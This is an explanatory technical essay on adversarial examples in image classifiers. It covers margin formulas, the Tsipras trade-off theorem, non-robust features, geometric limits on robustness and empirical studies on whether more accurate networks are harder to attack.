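For a linear classifier, the margin has an exact formula. With two classes, the classifier computes a score $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and chooses the label by its sign. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, no term can exceed $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so

$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

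An attacker reaches this limit by changing every input by the full $\varepsilon$, in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. The label can flip once $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is as large as the score itself, so the $\ell_\infty$ margin is

$$m(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten makes every score ten times larger but leaves the margin unchanged, so a large score alone doesn't show that the classifier is robust.

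Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images, which have 3,072 inputs, has weights that are all +1 or −1 and gives an image a score of 50. Changing each input by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, to −46, which flips the label. The margin, the change per input that brings the score to zero, is 50/3,072, or about 4/255. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about $\sqrt{3{,}072}\times 8/255=1.7$. The score would have to move about 29 times as far to flip the label. Resistance to random noise is therefore poor evidence of resistance to an attack. The chosen change is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective as the random one, so the difference grows with the number of inputs $n$.

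Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That change is far larger than is usual for photographs, but people can still read the digits because the images are almost purely black and white. Adding random noise during training hardly helped. A small neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images after ordinary training, and 86.2% or 90.4% after training with noise, depending on the kind of noise.

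Neural networks are not linear, but a similar formula often gives a rough estimate of the margin: the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in that lead's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly near an image. That explanation is incomplete, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, networks are still close to linear on a slightly coarser scale, except in a few directions where the loss curves sharply. Many small changes can therefore still add up to a large one.

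The margins of accurate networks can be tiny. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet to 92.20% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 0.99% with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 0.00% with 8/255. This one example is enough to show that accuracy does not imply robustness, but it leaves open whether a network could have both.

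### A task where accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification task in which no classifier can be both. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

The weak features are normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is shifted slightly towards the label. With $d=10{,}000$ weak features and a shift of $\eta=0.03$, each one predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean of $0.03y$, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. With $p=0.95$, the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time.

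An attacker who can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon=2\eta=0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak feature. This shifts their means from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, the means for the other class, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The same attack barely affects the strong feature, because its value is +1 or −1 and a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, including nonlinear ones. If a classifier's accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the budget is at least $2\eta$, then

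$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

(Here $\delta$ is an error rate, not a perturbation.) For the proof, let $e_1$ be the classifier's error rate on examples whose strong feature agrees with the label, and $e_2$ its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees. The overall error rate is

$$p\,e_1+(1-p)\,e_2\le\delta.$$

Now apply the attack to an example whose strong feature agrees with its label. Its weak features point to the other class after the attack, so it looks exactly like an example of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier cannot tell the two apart. To answer correctly on the attacked example, it must give the answer that would be an error on the lookalike, which happens with probability $e_2$. By the same reasoning, it answers correctly with probability $e_1$ on attacked examples whose strong feature was wrong to begin with.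 Its accuracy under this attack is therefore $p\,e_2+(1-p)\,e_1$. Since $p$ is at least one half,

$$p\,e_2+(1-p)\,e_1\le\frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\,e_2+p\,e_1\big]\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy has $\delta=0.01$, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% accuracy and to 95% at 95% accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95% limit.

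### Which assumptions carry the result

The theorem holds only if the strong feature is unreliable. If $p$ were 1, a classifier could use that feature alone and be both perfectly accurate and robust. The theorem also requires a perturbation budget large enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's. Against a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the averaging classifier in the example still classifies 97.7% of inputs correctly.

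The classifier also has to give an attacked example its original label, even though the attack in this task makes it statistically identical to an example from the other class. For photographs, researchers limit perturbations to sizes at which people still see the same object, so people evidently use some information that the attack leaves intact. That information might be less reliable than all the information a network can use, as the strong feature is in this task. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks.

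Neither more training data nor better training can overcome this limit, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. But training does determine which of the possible classifiers results. For a standard linear method, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training on this kind of task gives more than 99% accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ for both.

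### Features that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real images also contain predictive but fragile features. For them, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0.$$

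It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but loses its correlation with the label under attack. In the numerical example above, the attack changes a weak feature's correlation from 0.03 to −0.03, but lowers the strong feature's only from 0.90 to 0.84.

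A single feature can also be fragile because it varies on a small scale. Ilyas and colleagues study this with normally distributed classes. Suppose one feature has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and a second, independent feature has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.05. The second is more reliable because its mean is two standard deviations from zero rather than one. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. Its accuracy is 98.7%, but this falls to 7.6% when an adversary can shift each feature by up to 0.2. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 84.1% accuracy and 78.8% under the same attack. The large weight on the second feature improves accuracy but shrinks the margin.

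To show that networks use such features in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels look wrong to people. They took a training image, say of a dog, and picked another label, such as "cat". They perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and stored it with the label "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unperturbed images with their true labels. Restricted ImageNet in the table is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird".

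| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new label fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the most striking result, a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 43.7%, more than four times the level of guessing. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned from the visible content would call dogs in the test set cats and be wrong almost every time. The network must instead have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real cat pictures. These patterns help to classify new images, so they aren't just quirks of the first network or its training sample.

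This also suggests why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks trained on similar data may rely on the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that reached higher test accuracy in that experiment were also, when trained in the ordinary way, more vulnerable to adversarial images made for the original network.

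### Objections to the feature explanation

One objection is that the perturbations may also carry some robust information. Gabriel Goh, whose comments Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that this leakage could explain a small amount of the test accuracy when the new labels are random. It cannot easily explain the accuracy when the new labels are fixed, because the robust features then point to the wrong class.

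Preetum Nakkiran showed that not every adversarial example depends on useful features by constructing perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. A new network trained on these examples learns nothing that helps on the test set. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim that useful non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability, and that this vulnerability will persist as long as training does not discourage networks from using those features.

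*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. The researchers built image sets with only robust or only non-robust features and trained models on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three were self-supervised, meaning the model learns without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. The researchers then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each model had learned. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy obtained from ordinary images under every training method, while non-robust features gave only 31% under the worst method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

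That may be right, but these classifiers learn from labels, and a shortcut can improve their accuracy as much as any other feature can. Another of the paper's findings weakens the original evidence more. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set from which they tried to remove the non-robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues found only limited robustness when they tested such networks with AutoAttack. The relabelling experiment's evidence that fragile features help accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that removing them makes networks robust.

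### Limits for any classifier

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives limits on robustness without assuming anything about the classifier. It assumes instead that a generator $g$ produces each image from a list $z$ of $d$ random numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution. It also assumes that a small change to $z makes only a small change to the image, so that two lists a distance $t$ apart produce images at most $Lt$ apart, where $L$ is a constant.

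The proof uses a fact about normal distributions in many dimensions, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a region contains a share $\Phi(a)$ of the probability, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, then adding every point within a distance $t$ of the region increases its share to at least $\Phi(a+t)$. If a classifier splits the lists into two equally likely classes, each class has a share of $\Phi(0)=50\%$. Enlarging one class by a distance of 2 increases its share to at least $\Phi(2)=97.7\%$, so at least 47.7% of all lists belong to the other class but are within 2 of the boundary. The same is true with the classes swapped, so at least 95.4% of all lists are within 2 of the boundary. In 100 dimensions, a typical list has a length of about 10, so a well-chosen change of a fifth of that length is nearly always enough to change the label.

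For images, if no class has a probability above one half, this gives

$$\Pr[\text{distance to another label}\le\eta]\ge 1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

With $\eta=2L$, the right-hand side is 83%. The typical length of $z$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$ but the distance to the boundary does not, so the limit becomes stricter relative to the size of an image as $d$ grows.

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit on robustness for CIFAR-10, using a generator trained to produce images from 100 random numbers. They found that for any classifier, a quarter of the images can be misclassified after a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's norm. Real networks were far below this limit, with a corresponding figure of 0.02% for an ordinary wide ResNet and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The limit also leaves room for robustness at the usual budgets. If typical pixel values are about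 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 28, and 10% of that is 2.8, several times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

The result limits the robustness of accurate and inaccurate classifiers alike, so it does not show a conflict between accuracy and robustness. It also counts any change of answer, even if the new answer is right. If a perfectly accurate classifier changes its answer between two generated images, the images belong to different classes. Tsipras and colleagues object that limits of this kind do not explain why adversarial training makes networks so much more robust. The assumption that natural images come from a smooth generator with many dimensions is also open to doubt. Such a generator would place images of different classes close together, and Fawzi and colleagues note that if people really are robust to small changes, it cannot correctly describe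 natural images.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes are. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the $\ell_\infty$ distance on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the smallest distances they found. They left out a few images each from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet that were duplicates with conflicting labels or were very noisy. For comparison, they shuffled the labels at random.

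| Dataset | Usual budget $\varepsilon$ | Closest training images | Closest test and training image | Closest training images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

Any two images with different true labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so an attacker who changes an image by $\varepsilon$ cannot move it halfway to any image of another class.

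The paper proves that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever all possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. The classifier picks the class closest to its input, where the distance to a class is the distance to the nearest possible image of that class. Suppose an attacker moves an image $x$ of class $y$ by less than $r$, to $x'$. Then $x'$ is less than $r$ from class $y$, because $x$ belongs to that class. Every other class is at least $2r$ from $x$, so it is more than $r$ from $x'$. The classifier therefore still picks $y$. If all possible CIFAR-10 images were as well separated as those in the training set, $r$ would be 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual limit on perturbations.

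Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in the image datasets they studied. Their argument requires the classes to be separated. The task used by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet that condition, because its normal distributions overlap and its strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class.

However, the measurements are weak evidence that the condition holds for images in general. The theorem concerns all possible images of each class, and a sample can only overestimate the distance between classes. In thousands of dimensions, two images nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel, so the classes look well separated in almost any sample. Even when CIFAR-10 is given random labels, which nobody can predict on new images, the smallest distance between images with different labels is 0.125, twice the required $2\varepsilon$.

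The task of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass this separation test. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the version with 10,000 weak features, the closest two examples from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far more than the $2\varepsilon$ of 0.12. Yet no classifier for that task can have both 99% accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy. The classes can therefore be widely separated in a sample even when a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable on new examples.

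The measurements show that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on the images in these datasets. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by training networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, such a network had 100.00% accuracy on unmodified images and 99.99% under attack. Standard network designs are therefore flexible enough to fit known images robustly, but this is only weak evidence that they could learn to do the same for new ones.

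### Where robust training falls short

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues trained networks without access to the test images, using several methods. One was adversarial training. Another, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when a perturbation changes the network's output, and a setting $\beta$ controls how heavy the penalty is. They also measured the steepness of each network around the test images, as the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. A steep network can lose its lead over a short distance. These are results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and a 10-step PGD attack:

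| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust generalization gap | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00 | 426 |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 43.51% | 49.94 | 26 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 98.93% | 84.46% | 48.58% | 42.65 | 13 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$, with dropout | 96.60% | 84.69% | 52.32% | 26.49 | 8 |

The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images, nearly 50 points higher than on test images. It had enough capacity to be robust on those training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones. Adding dropout to TRADES narrowed the gap between robust training and test accuracy by 16 points and raised robust test accuracy by almost 4. With adversarial training, however, dropout slightly lowered robust test accuracy, from 43.51% to 43.07%.

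Yang and colleagues take these gaps as a sign that current training methods cause the trade-off. The results are consistent with that explanation, but also with a limit in the data, because a network can memorize robust answers for its training images even when no classifier could give robust answers for new ones. Robust learning may also simply need more images. Dropout did not remove the loss of accuracy, since the best robust network in the table was still 9 points below the ordinary one. Each result comes from a single run, and a stronger attack lowered robust accuracy further, usually by 1 to 5 points.

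### How much accuracy a robust classifier has to lose

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study how far robustness can move the decision boundary when the classifier can take any shape. They compare two classifiers for a task with two classes. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class at every point, so no other classifier has higher accuracy on unperturbed data. The robust classifier has the highest possible robust accuracy for a budget $\varepsilon$. Morris and colleagues measure the distance $D$ between the two by finding the point in one classifier's region for a class that is farthest from the other's region. In any bounded part of the space, they prove that

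$$D\le\begin{cases}C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon}&\text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners}\\C_1\,\varepsilon&\text{if it is smooth,}\end{cases}$$

where $C_0$ and $C_1$ do not depend on $\varepsilon$.

The proof considers a change that might improve the most robust classifier. Suppose the classifier's region for class 1 extends a distance $D$ into territory where class 0 is more probable, and a ball of radius $r$ is cut out of the region there. The paper assumes that the advantage of the more probable class grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary, so the cut reduces error by at least $cD$ per unit of volume, for some constant $c$. The cut also creates a new boundary, where perturbations can cause errors, and this adds at most about $C\varepsilon/r$ per unit of volume. The reduction can't exceed the increase, because the original classifier was already the most robust,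 so $cD\le C\varepsilon/r$. When the Bayes boundary has corners, the proof uses a ball with a radius proportional to $D$, so $D^2$ is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. Next to a smooth boundary, the ball can have a fixed radius, so $D$ itself is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$.

An earlier result by Morris and Murray gave only a limit proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For $d=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, that factor is 0.999, compared with 0.18 for $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. But the new constants still depend on the dimension. For smooth boundaries, $C_1$ is typically proportional to $d$, and $d\varepsilon$ is about 96 for these images, so unless the rest of the constant is very small, the limit allows the boundary to move by more than the whole pixel range.

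The theorem also limits the distance between boundaries, not the loss of test accuracy. A small shift in the boundary affects few images if few lie near it, but in high dimensions most may lie near it. In the example from Fawzi and colleagues, at least 95% of the points were closer to the boundary than a fifth of their typical length.

For training on a finite sample, the guarantee requires at least about $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, or roughly $10^{6{,}900}$ images if CIFAR-10 images could vary freely in all 3,072 dimensions. We can therefore infer something from the result about what is possible in principle, but almost nothing about what a network can learn from 50,000 images.

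Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on simple classifiers, including that of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as a result about linear classifiers. Nakkiran had shown, for a different task, that linear classifiers cannot be both accurate and robust, and suggested that robustness may require more complex ones. But the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues holds for classifiers of any complexity, so greater flexibility cannot explain why it differs from the result of Morris and colleagues. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Morris and colleagues assume continuous probability densities and describe how the boundary behaves as the perturbation budget shrinks. Tsipras and colleagues use a strong feature that takes only two values, and they need a budget large enough to make one class look like the other.

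### Neither claim holds in general

A small change to the task of Tsipras and colleagues shows that accuracy alone does not determine robustness. If the strong feature is always right ($p=1$) and the 10,000 weak features are kept, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 100% accuracy and 100% robust accuracy with a budget of 0.06. A classifier that averages the weak features has 99.87% accuracy but only 0.13% robust accuracy with the same budget. Test accuracy would barely distinguish the two. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate, but ordinary training produces a fragile one and only robust training produces one that is also perfectly robust.

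An accurate classifier is therefore not necessarily robust, either in theory or in practice. Some tasks allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, while others, such as the original task with $p=0.95$, do not. Researchers don't yet know whether classifying photographs allows both at the perturbation sizes usually tested. The relabelling experiment shows that networks gain accuracy from fragile features, though it doesn't show that they need them. The classes are far enough apart that a robust classifier exists for the images already collected, but it may not be possible to learn one that works as well on new images.

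## Whether more accurate classifiers are harder to attack

Two early comparisons of ImageNet networks reached opposite conclusions. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, found that fooling more accurate networks required larger perturbations. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found that it required smaller ones. Both studies tested networks with ordinary training, and the second included every design from the first, in some cases in a slightly later version.

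Later studies have found both positive and negative correlations between accuracy and robustness to attack. At the usual perturbation budgets, though, accuracy makes little difference, because strong attacks defeat nearly all ordinarily trained networks.

### Eight networks and a single gradient

Rozsa and colleagues tested eight networks, whose error rates on the ImageNet validation set ranged from 43.2% for AlexNet to 25.1% for a 152-layer ResNet. They chose 10,000 training images, ten per class, that all eight networks classified correctly. For each image they measured the distortion, which is the size of the smallest perturbation an attack used to change the label.

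Rozsa and colleagues used three attacks, each of which computes one gradient and then moves the image in a straight line until the label changes. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, another attack uses the raw gradient, and the third also raises the score of the most similar wrong class. The attacks generally had to distort an image more to change the label given by a more accurate network. To change the label of one photograph of a tiger shark, the raw-gradient attack had to alter at least one pixel by 1 brightness level for a 16-layer VGG network, 5 for a 50-layer ResNet and 9 for a 152-layer ResNet. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks learn features that separate the classes better.

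A large distortion may mean that the network has a wide margin, but it may also mean that the attack moved in a poor direction. Distortion is only an upper bound on the margin, because a better attack might find a closer point with a different label. The gradient gives the best direction for a very small step, but if the loss curves, a straight line in that direction can miss the nearest part of the boundary. For some images, the gradient was exactly zero or no step along it changed the label.

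Using training images is a further problem because a network that fits them more closely may have wider margins around them than around new images.

### Eighteen networks and stronger attacks

Su and colleagues tested 18 networks from seven families on 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set, leaving out the images that each network misclassified. They used four attacks. One was FGSM, and another was iterative FGSM, which works much like PGD. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for an image $x$ close to the original $x_0$ by solving

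$$\min_x\ \lambda f(x,t)+\|x-x_0\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ falls as the score of a target label $t$ overtakes the other scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters compared with staying close to $x_0$. The fourth attack, EAD-L1, adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes.

Most of the tests were targeted, so the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, either a random one or the one with the lowest predicted probability. Targeted FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time, but C&W and EAD-L1 succeeded almost every time on almost every network. Because success rates that close to 100% can't be used to rank the networks, Su and colleagues used binary search to find the smallest distortion with which each attack still worked. For 100 of the images, they also computed a CLEVER score, which estimates a lower bound on the margin without running an attack.

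All three measures pointed the same way. For iterative FGSM with random targets, the researchers fitted the line

$$\ell_\infty\text{ distortion}=0.01\times[2.9\ln(\text{error})+6.2],$$

where the error is 1 minus the accuracy. Halving the error lowers the distortion by $0.029\times\ln 2\approx0.02$, or about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Su and colleagues put this at roughly 60% of AlexNet's distortion, and concluded that designers who pursue accuracy alone sacrifice robustness.

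Each network was tested on different images, which could have skewed the comparison. A more accurate network also gets some harder images right, and these may have smaller margins, which would lower its average. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, and found the same trend.

### A line through six networks

Su and colleagues fitted the line to only six of the 18 networks. The last column shows the distortion calculated from the formula for each network, not the measured value.

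| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Distortion on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 million | 56.9% | 0.038 |
| VGG, 19 layers | 144 million | 71.1% | 0.026 |
| VGG, 16 layers | 138 million | 71.5% | 0.026 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 60.6 million | 77.8% | 0.018 |
| Inception-ResNet | 56.1 million | 80.4% | 0.015 |
| NASNet | 88.9 million | 82.7% | 0.011 |

These six networks are the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness. Of any two networks on such a frontier, the more accurate must be the less robust, or it would beat the other on both. The line would therefore slope downwards even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated across the 18 networks. The frontier does show that the most accurate network was not also the most robust, because that network would then have been the only one on the frontier.

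Networks off the frontier fit the line badly, and some are both inaccurate and easy to attack. MobileNet-0.50-160 has half the standard number of channels and takes images of 160 by 160 pixels. Its accuracy is 59.1%, so the line predicts a distortion of 0.036, nearly as high as AlexNet's, but it was among the most vulnerable networks on every measure. An even smaller MobileNet had the lowest accuracy of all, 41.5%, and was also less robust than AlexNet.

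The line also doesn't extend to today's networks. It reaches zero at an error of 11.8%, so it would give a negative distortion for any network with more than 88.2% accuracy. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a network with 89.57% accuracy, and it was among the hardest to fool in their experiments.

### Family, depth and size

Su and colleagues found that networks from the same family were about equally robust, even when they differed in depth and size. The family mattered more than the number of parameters. AlexNet and the 152-layer ResNet both have about 60 million parameters, but on the fitted line, fooling AlexNet takes twice as much distortion.

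Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were slightly more robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The deeper ResNets were also more accurate, at 75.6% with 50 layers, 77.0% with 101 and 77.8% with 152. Accuracy and robustness therefore rose together among the ResNets, although along the frontier more accurate models were less robust.

The MobileNet results are harder to interpret. The three versions differ in both number of channels and input image size, so comparing them cannot show which of the two affects robustness. The networks' small size alone does not explain their vulnerability, since network size mattered little elsewhere.

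The family also matters when an attacker makes a perturbation on one network and uses it against another. In Su and colleagues' tests with iterative FGSM, perturbations made on one ResNet or DenseNet fooled others of the same family almost every time, but often failed on other families. The perturbations that worked best across families came from the VGG networks, which are neither the most nor the least accurate.

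Rozsa and colleagues found much less transfer. Only 12.1% of the FGSM images made on a 101-layer ResNet fooled the 50-layer one. Perturbation size probably explains much of the difference. Rozsa and colleagues used the smallest perturbation that fooled the 101-layer network, while Su and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 for the results above, many times the usual 4/255.

### How the test can reverse the correlation

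The two early studies have overlapping designs, so the choice of attack probably explains much of the conflict between them. AlexNet was the most robust network when Su and colleagues recomputed the gradient at each step, but not when Rozsa and colleagues followed a single gradient. The iterative attacks should give better estimates of the margin, but they had to reach a specific wrong label. That usually takes a larger change than reaching any wrong label, and targeted and untargeted attacks may rank networks differently.

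A strong attack can give a misleading measure of robustness if its goal is harder to reach on some networks than on others. The C&W attack has a setting $\kappa$ that requires the target label's score to exceed every other label's by a given margin. MobileNet-0.50-160 was one of the easiest networks to fool when no margin was required, but at $\kappa=40$ the attack almost never succeeded on it. Networks produce scores on different scales, so a margin of 40 may be out of reach on a network whose scores never spread that far.

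Measuring robust accuracy at a fixed budget can also give a different ranking from measuring average distortion. In this invented example, both networks classify every unperturbed test image correctly:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 1/255 for half the images, 9/255 for the rest | 4/255 for every image |
| Average margin | 5/255 | 4/255 |
| Robust accuracy at 2/255 | 50% | 100% |
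| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 50% | 0% |

Network A has the larger average margin and is more robust at the larger budget, 8/255, but it is less robust at the smaller budget, 2/255. If networks like A were also more accurate on other images, higher accuracy would go with greater robustness at 8/255 and lower robustness at 2/255.

The size of the input image affects $\ell_2$ distances. Doubling an image's height and width gives it four times as many pixels, so changing every pixel by the same amount produces twice the $\ell_2$ distance. Su and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing the distance by the number of pixels, but that overcorrects, giving the larger image half the value of the smaller one. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels would have given both images the same value. Their correction therefore makes networks with larger inputs, which tend to be more accurate,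 look easier to attack.

Linsley and colleagues tested 283 networks and found that distortion rose with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean the same order on both measures). They reported plain $\ell_2$ distances, which favour networks with larger inputs. Their most accurate network takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, so the same change per pixel gives a distance 1.5 times as large as it would at 224 by 224. Image size cannot fully explain the disagreement between the two groups, because each group's trend kept its direction when they used $\ell_\infty$ distances. Linsley and colleagues' correlation was then 0.72.

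The same attack size can also mean different changes to the original image, because many networks divide pixel values by a standard deviation before processing them. If an attacker adds 0.02 after this step, the change is about 1/255 of the original pixel range for a network that divides by 0.225, but about 2.5/255 for one that divides by 0.5.

Finally, the correlation depends on which networks are in the sample. Su and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, from AlexNet in 2012 to networks from 2017. Linsley and colleagues included 123 vision transformers, which withstood larger perturbations than the convolutional networks. If transformers in such a sample also tend to be more accurate, the overall correlation can be positive even if more accurate networks are no harder to attack within either group.

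Their attack was also fairly weak, using only three steps of PGD for each budget in the binary search. The most accurate network seemed about as hard to fool as adversarially trained ResNets. That would be remarkable for an ordinarily trained network, and three steps are too few to establish it.

### Strong attacks at the usual budget

The differences between ordinarily trained networks mostly disappear when the attack is strong and the budget is 8/255. Mądry and colleagues trained two ResNets on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, one with layers ten times as wide as the other:

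| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |

The wide network was more accurate on clean images and under both attacks. Its 2.7-point advantage under PGD is larger than chance would produce on 10,000 images, but an attacker still succeeds on more than 96% of them. The measured accuracies under attack are also upper bounds. The ordinarily trained networks in the tests by Tsipras and colleagues, by Yang and colleagues and on RobustBench had more than 92% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at about the same attack budget.

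Robust accuracy barely varies among these networks, so any correlation with test accuracy is hard to detect. Networks that all fail the standard test can still differ in their accuracy under smaller perturbation budgets, or in the average distortion needed to fool them.

### What a one-step attack seems to show

One-step attacks leave more images correctly classified, and so more room for apparent differences. Sen and Dasgupta (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, ran FGSM on three networks with ordinary ImageNet training. These are the accuracies implied by the error rates they printed:

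| FGSM budget | ResNet-34 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.90% | 74.74% | 84.90% |
| 0.01 | 16.56% | 17.24% | 20.92% |
| 0.02 | 6.44% | 8.90% | 9.92% |
| 0.05 | 3.24% | 4.86% | 5.62% |
| 0.08 | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.58% |
| 0.10 | 3.08% | 4.60% | 5.90% |

The budgets are smaller than they look because they seem to apply to rescaled pixel values. Sen and Dasgupta describe 0.02 as a change of about one brightness level in 255, which would fit pixel values divided by a standard deviation of about 0.225. On that scale, the largest budget is about 6/255.

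They conclude that the DenseNet looked the most robust. It was also the most accurate without an attack, and it led the ResNet by 3.5 points at a budget of 0.02. That lead is unlikely to be due to chance, because the error rates are all multiples of 0.02%, which suggests a test set of 5,000 images. But GoogLeNet, the least accurate of the three without an attack, did better than the ResNet at every budget, so the models' order under attack does not match their order by accuracy.

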